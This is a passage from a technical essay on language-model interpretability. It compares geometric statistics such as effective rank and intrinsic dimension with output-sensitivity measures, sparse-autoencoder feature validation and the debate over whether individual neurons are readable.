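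Existing measurements suggest that the peak in intrinsic dimension would have been a poor guide to the layer where the character count is easiest to read. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes read the count best at layer 5. In the closely related Llama 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension only began to rise at about layer 6 or 7, so a researcher who started at the peak would have looked too late in the network. But their passages were not wrapped to a fixed width, so a fairer test would measure both statistics at every layer on the same text with and without line breaks, and check whether the difference is greatest where the count is easiest to read. Even then, the researcher would already need to suspect that line breaks mattered.

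## Testing which directions the model uses

Whole-layer statistics describe how hidden states vary, but some of that variation may not affect later layers. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 10,000 along one direction and 1 along each of 99 others. The participation ratio is about 1.02, but if the first direction has no effect on later layers and the others have equal effects, the model uses 99 directions. The ratio can also overstate how many directions the model uses. It is 100 when 100 directions have equal variance, even if only one of them affects later layers.

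Earlier experiments came close to the first case. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layers had little effect on its predictions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that Pythia-1B and OLMo-2 7B could answer science questions without their leading principal components, but not with those components alone. Both experiments started from the directions of greatest variance and tested whether the model needed them. Researchers can also start from the output, find the directions that affect a prediction most, and count them.

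### Directions that change the prediction

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, took this second approach. They run a model on a text up to some layer, add a small vector δ to the hidden states, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The scores for the possible next tokens change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores. The effect on the probabilities also depends on p, the list of probabilities before the change. KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart, changes by about

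½ δᵀKδ, with K = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The eigenvectors of K are directions in hidden-state space, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly a small change in that direction affects the prediction. K is too large to store, but one can compute its product with any vector by differentiating forwards through the later layers, multiplying by F, and differentiating backwards through the same layers.

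With only two possible next tokens, the formula reduces to ½p(1 − p)Δ², where Δ is the change in the gap between their scores. A Δ of 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.005 when the tokens are equally likely, but only 0.0002 when one has a probability of 99%. A direction can therefore affect the model's predictions much more in one sentence than in another.

Mudarisov and colleagues applied the method to ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They moved the hidden states by equal distances along the most sensitive directions and at right angles to them. At almost every layer, moving along the sensitive directions changed the prediction by orders of magnitude more, and the gap usually widened towards the output.

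Some gap was inevitable because the directions were chosen for their sensitivity. But the experiment shows that the gap is large and that it persists for pushes of finite size, even though K describes only very small ones. Comparing the sensitive directions with the same number of principal components would show how well variance predicts which directions the model uses.

### Output-weighted rank

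Mudarisov and colleagues counted the sensitive directions by applying the participation ratio to the eigenvalues of K instead of those of the covariance matrix. This output-weighted rank grew gradually with depth, especially in the middle and later layers, but stayed far below the number of dimensions in the hidden states.

In many decoders, ordinary effective rank instead collapses in the early layers, when the first token's vector becomes very long, and recovers near the output. The output-weighted rank should not show this collapse. The first token's vector affects other tokens only after a normalisation step divides it by its length, so a change of fixed size has less effect when the vector is longer. Making the vector 1,000 times as long reduces the effect of the same change on the scores to about a thousandth, and its contribution to K to about a millionth. The token that dominates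 the covariance matrix can therefore contribute almost nothing to K. However, the two curves come from different texts, so measuring both ranks on the same hidden states would be a better comparison.

A low output-weighted rank can also simply reflect a small number of plausible next tokens. If only m tokens are plausible, F has a rank of about m − 1, and the rank of K cannot be higher than that of F. With two plausible tokens, only one direction affects the prediction to this approximation, however much other information the hidden states contain. Averaging K over many predictions raises the limit, because different predictions depend on different directions. In the computing requirements that Mudarisov and colleagues list, each set of estimates uses 32 texts. With one prediction per text and five plausible tokens for each, the average K would have a rank of at most about 128 (32 × 4), even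 in a model with thousands of coordinates.

K also covers only one prediction at a time, whereas a hidden state can affect many later ones. Deleting the subspace that represents the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. Those directions would count as nearly neutral under K for most other tokens, although they are part of one of the best-understood computations in a language model.

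Neither rank combines variance with sensitivity. For one token's hidden state with covariance matrix C, the average predicted effect of its natural variation is half the sum of the eigenvalues of KC. These eigenvalues have a useful property. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A and adjust the later layers to keep the predictions the same, C becomes ACAᵀ and K becomes A⁻ᵀKA⁻¹. Their product becomes

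A⁻ᵀ(KC)Aᵀ,

which has the same eigenvalues as KC. The participation ratio of these eigenvalues would therefore be immune to whitening and to the rescaling that can change ordinary effective rank without changing what a model predicts. In the opening example with one high-variance direction, it would correctly give 99. Natural variation is often too large for the approximation behind K, though, so the combined measure would need testing with real interventions.

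Mudarisov and colleagues also used K to decide how much to compress each layer. At moderate settings, this damaged predictions less than uniform compression did in several models, including Qwen2.5 3B and OLMo-3 7B, but it helped little in some Llama and Gemma models. These results are evidence that K identifies directions that matter for prediction, but they don't show that a person could name what any of those directions represents.

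### Features that match but never activate

SAEs have the opposite weakness. They supply directions that people can try to name, but the model may not use those directions in its computation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. It learned to represent 22 and dropped the other 10.

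Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 dictionary directions on the compressed states. A feature counted as recovered if the absolute cosine between its true direction and some dictionary direction was at least 0.90. Bal then presented each feature alone, set the activation of its matched direction to zero and measured the effect on the model's output. The specificity score is the fall in that feature's output divided by the average change in the others, so a score of 1 means that zeroing the direction affected the target no more than the average other feature.

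With four active directions per input, the SAE recovered all 22 features, with a median specificity of 134. But two of the 22 matched directions were never active in 500 samples containing their feature, so deleting them had no effect. These two were among the best geometric matches in the experiment, with absolute cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998.

The toy model stored features 1 and 8 in almost exactly opposite directions, and the same dictionary direction was the best match for both. Activations in this SAE cannot be negative, so that direction is active when feature 1 is present but never when feature 8 is. Features 0 and 5 formed a second such pair.

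Ignoring the cosine's sign therefore creates these two false recoveries. A rule that required a positive cosine would have rejected feature 8's match, whose cosine is −0.9997. The dictionary has 128 directions for 22 features, so it may also contain a correct direction for feature 8 that the matching procedure missed because its cosine was slightly smaller in absolute value.

Steering and deletion gave opposite results for these features. When Bal pushed the state opposite to the matched direction, feature 8's output rose by 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs. Someone could therefore use the direction to control feature 8, but would never detect the feature by monitoring its activation.

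Bal also audited a worse SAE with 13 active directions per input and found that 17 of its 22 matches (77%) had no causal effect. Bal reports this as up to 77% of recovered features, but the 22 matches include unrecovered features, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above the 0.90 threshold. In a repeat with fully controlled computation, the SAE recovered 18 features, and three of them (17%) had inactive matches, again all from opposite pairs.

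Bal proposes a second mechanism, in which a well-placed direction never becomes active because other directions always fill the 13 places. This could explain many of the inactive matches in the first run. In the repeat, though, the only evidence for it is one borderline feature, which counted as recovered on Windows but not on Linux.

The same audit of a public SAE for GPT-2 is too small to give a reliable rate of inactive matches. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and lowered the required cosine to 0.5, but only seven passed. One of the seven had an inactive match, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The median specificity was 1.63, so deleting a matched direction typically affected its own concept only slightly more than the others.

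The same dictionary direction was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This might be because the hidden states are anisotropic, with most of their variance along a few directions. Bal estimated each concept's direction by subtracting the average hidden state of eight prompts without the concept from that of eight prompts with it. If the prompts also vary in other ways, this difference includes random error, with a quarter of the hidden states' variance along every direction. The error would then lie mainly along the few high-variance directions, and unrelated concepts could appear to share one. This would also explain why some of the eight cosines were positive and others negative. Repeating the match with more prompts, or after removing the top principal components, would test this explanation.

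### Single-token features at different depths

Features tied to a single token make a cleaner test in real models, because there is little doubt about what they represent. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features whose dictionary direction closely matched one token's embedding, across 208 layers in seven combinations of model and SAE. They deleted each feature by subtracting its contribution from the hidden state, then measured the change in the model's score for that token. In 178 of the layers, the score fell significantly more than when they deleted random features with similar activations.

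The effect was much larger in late layers. The table shows the average change in the token's score for two Gemma models, each with SAEs from two sources. GemmaScope is a public collection of SAEs. Other researchers trained the BatchTopK SAEs, which use a variant of TopK.

| Model and SAE | First quarter of layers | Last quarter of layers | Layers with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | −0.020 | −0.262 | 26 of 26 |
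| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | −0.006 | −0.182 | 24 of 25 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | −0.010 | −0.043 | 9 of 26 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | −0.070 | −0.229 | 18 of 25 |

If the other scores stay the same, a fall of 0.262 reduces the odds of the token by 23%, while a fall of 0.020 reduces them by 2%. "Necessary" is a strong word for these features, since the model can usually still predict the token without them.

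The choice of features may explain part of the increase with depth. Gemma models use the same matrix to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Near the output, removing a vector that points along a token's embedding therefore lowers that token's score almost entirely because of how the score is calculated, whether or not the SAE has found anything special. Cho and colleagues checked this by comparing the features with others equally well aligned with an embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases tested, so alignment doesn't explain all of it.

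Early deletions changed the score less than late deletions did, but caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers. Cho and colleagues conclude that early features influence the output through the layers that follow, while late features act on it directly. If their total adds up the disruption in every later layer, however, it favors early features because more layers follow them. In a model with 26 layers, those in the first quarter have about nine times as many layers after them as those in the last quarter. Dividing the total by the number of later layers would show whether early deletions really spread further.

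The two Gemma 3 1B rows are the most relevant to geometric statistics. Both sets of SAEs were applied to the same model, but deletion had a significant effect in twice as many layers for one set as for the other. Effective rank is the same for both sets, so it cannot predict this difference.

Single-token features do differ from the others in the dictionary's own geometry. In GPT-2, their directions had an average cosine of 0.103 with one another, compared with 0.022 for the remaining features. Their intrinsic dimension was lower, about 60 compared with 118, but there were far fewer single-token features, and neighbour-based estimates tend to be lower for smaller samples.

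### One main job per neuron

These difficulties would matter less if people could read a network without training a dictionary first. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they often can. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and had earlier helped to spread the opposite view. The essay is about neurons in the feed-forward network, not the hidden-state coordinates that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied in BERT. Each feed-forward neuron computes one number from the hidden state, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the hidden state.

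Many researchers had concluded that neurons combine unrelated concepts because networks have more concepts to represent than neurons. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a V-shape detector. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. These additional cases make the explanation more convincing than if it covered only cats and cars.

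For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and the audit treats each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that:

- about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% have two related jobs
- 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

The audit depends on judgements about what counts as a single function. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi, Cammarata describes looking for one idea behind everything that activates a neuron, and trying to express it without listing nouns. One neuron seemed to respond to the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text, but the addresses, when decoded, also contained "pr" words. Another first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation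 and counts the later meanings as offshoots of the first.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he still sees several of the essay's examples as mixtures of meanings and considers the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". A chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas, so the number of jobs a neuron seems to have depends on how long a chain the reader accepts. A stricter test would fix each description in advance and score how well it predicts the neuron's activation on new text, including text that activates it only weakly.

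The often-repeated rise in readable neurons from 1.7% to 90% also compares different things, as thezvi points out. The lower figure comes from a 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. For that same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, with a random error of about four percentage points. But Cammarata used newer AI tools, so this comparison doesn't isolate a change in the models or their legibility.

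Random directions are another necessary comparison. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to find patterns in BERT, people found them about as often for random directions as for individual coordinates. For Qwen3-32B, one could mix the activations of many neurons by a random rotation and ask the same readers to describe both the neurons and the mixtures, without telling them which were which. A 90% success rate for neurons would support the claim about them only if the rate for the mixtures was much lower. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), includes random-direction baselines and tests whether descriptions predict how neurons activate.

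### What neurons add, and how many it takes

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts but make a similar contribution to the model's output in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that helps produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

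Shone and Dunlap therefore examined what neurons contribute to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are useful units to study, but it doesn't measure how many roles a neuron has overall, because a neuron could respond to several unrelated inputs and add only one concept each time.

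Being able to interpret individual neurons also doesn't guarantee that we can understand the model's computation. Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Nanda's other concern, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that we can understand some of what a neuron does without understanding all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might serve an unexpected purpose when active alongside another neuron.

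The number of neurons involved in each prediction could also be a practical obstacle. In one model tested by Tigges and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, prediction error rose by only 2.9% when they kept the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons. That model sends each token through a few selected subnetworks, called experts, and the count excludes a shared expert that stayed fully active. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. As models grow, a full account of one prediction could therefore become longer even if each neuron becomes easier to describe.

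### Effective rank cannot identify readable neurons

If Cammarata is right, legibility depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose one neuron is active only for rivers and another only for prices, so rivers give the activations (1, 0) and prices give (0, 1). Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so each new coordinate responds to both rivers and prices. The effective rank is 2 in either case, because rotation doesn't change the singular values.

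The effective rank of the hidden states is even less relevant to this question. Rotating the hidden states and adjusting the weights to match leaves every feed-forward neuron's activations unchanged. Rotating the neuron activations in the same way would normally change the computation, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Individual neurons therefore have a special role in the computation that individual hidden-state coordinates lack in many models.

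To detect readable neurons, a statistic would have to be computed for each neuron separately. One candidate is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable's deviations from its mean divided by the square of its variance, which is high when a variable is usually near zero and occasionally large. If 100 independent neurons are each active 1% of the time, with values of 1 or −1, each has a kurtosis of 100. An equal mixture of all 100 has a kurtosis of about 4, close to the value of 3 for Gaussian noise. Kurtosis would thus distinguish the original neurons from their mixtures, although the effective rank is the same for both sets. But kurtosis measures only how rarely and strongly a neuron is active, so a neuron that responds to a few unrelated things would score as high as one with a single clear meaning.
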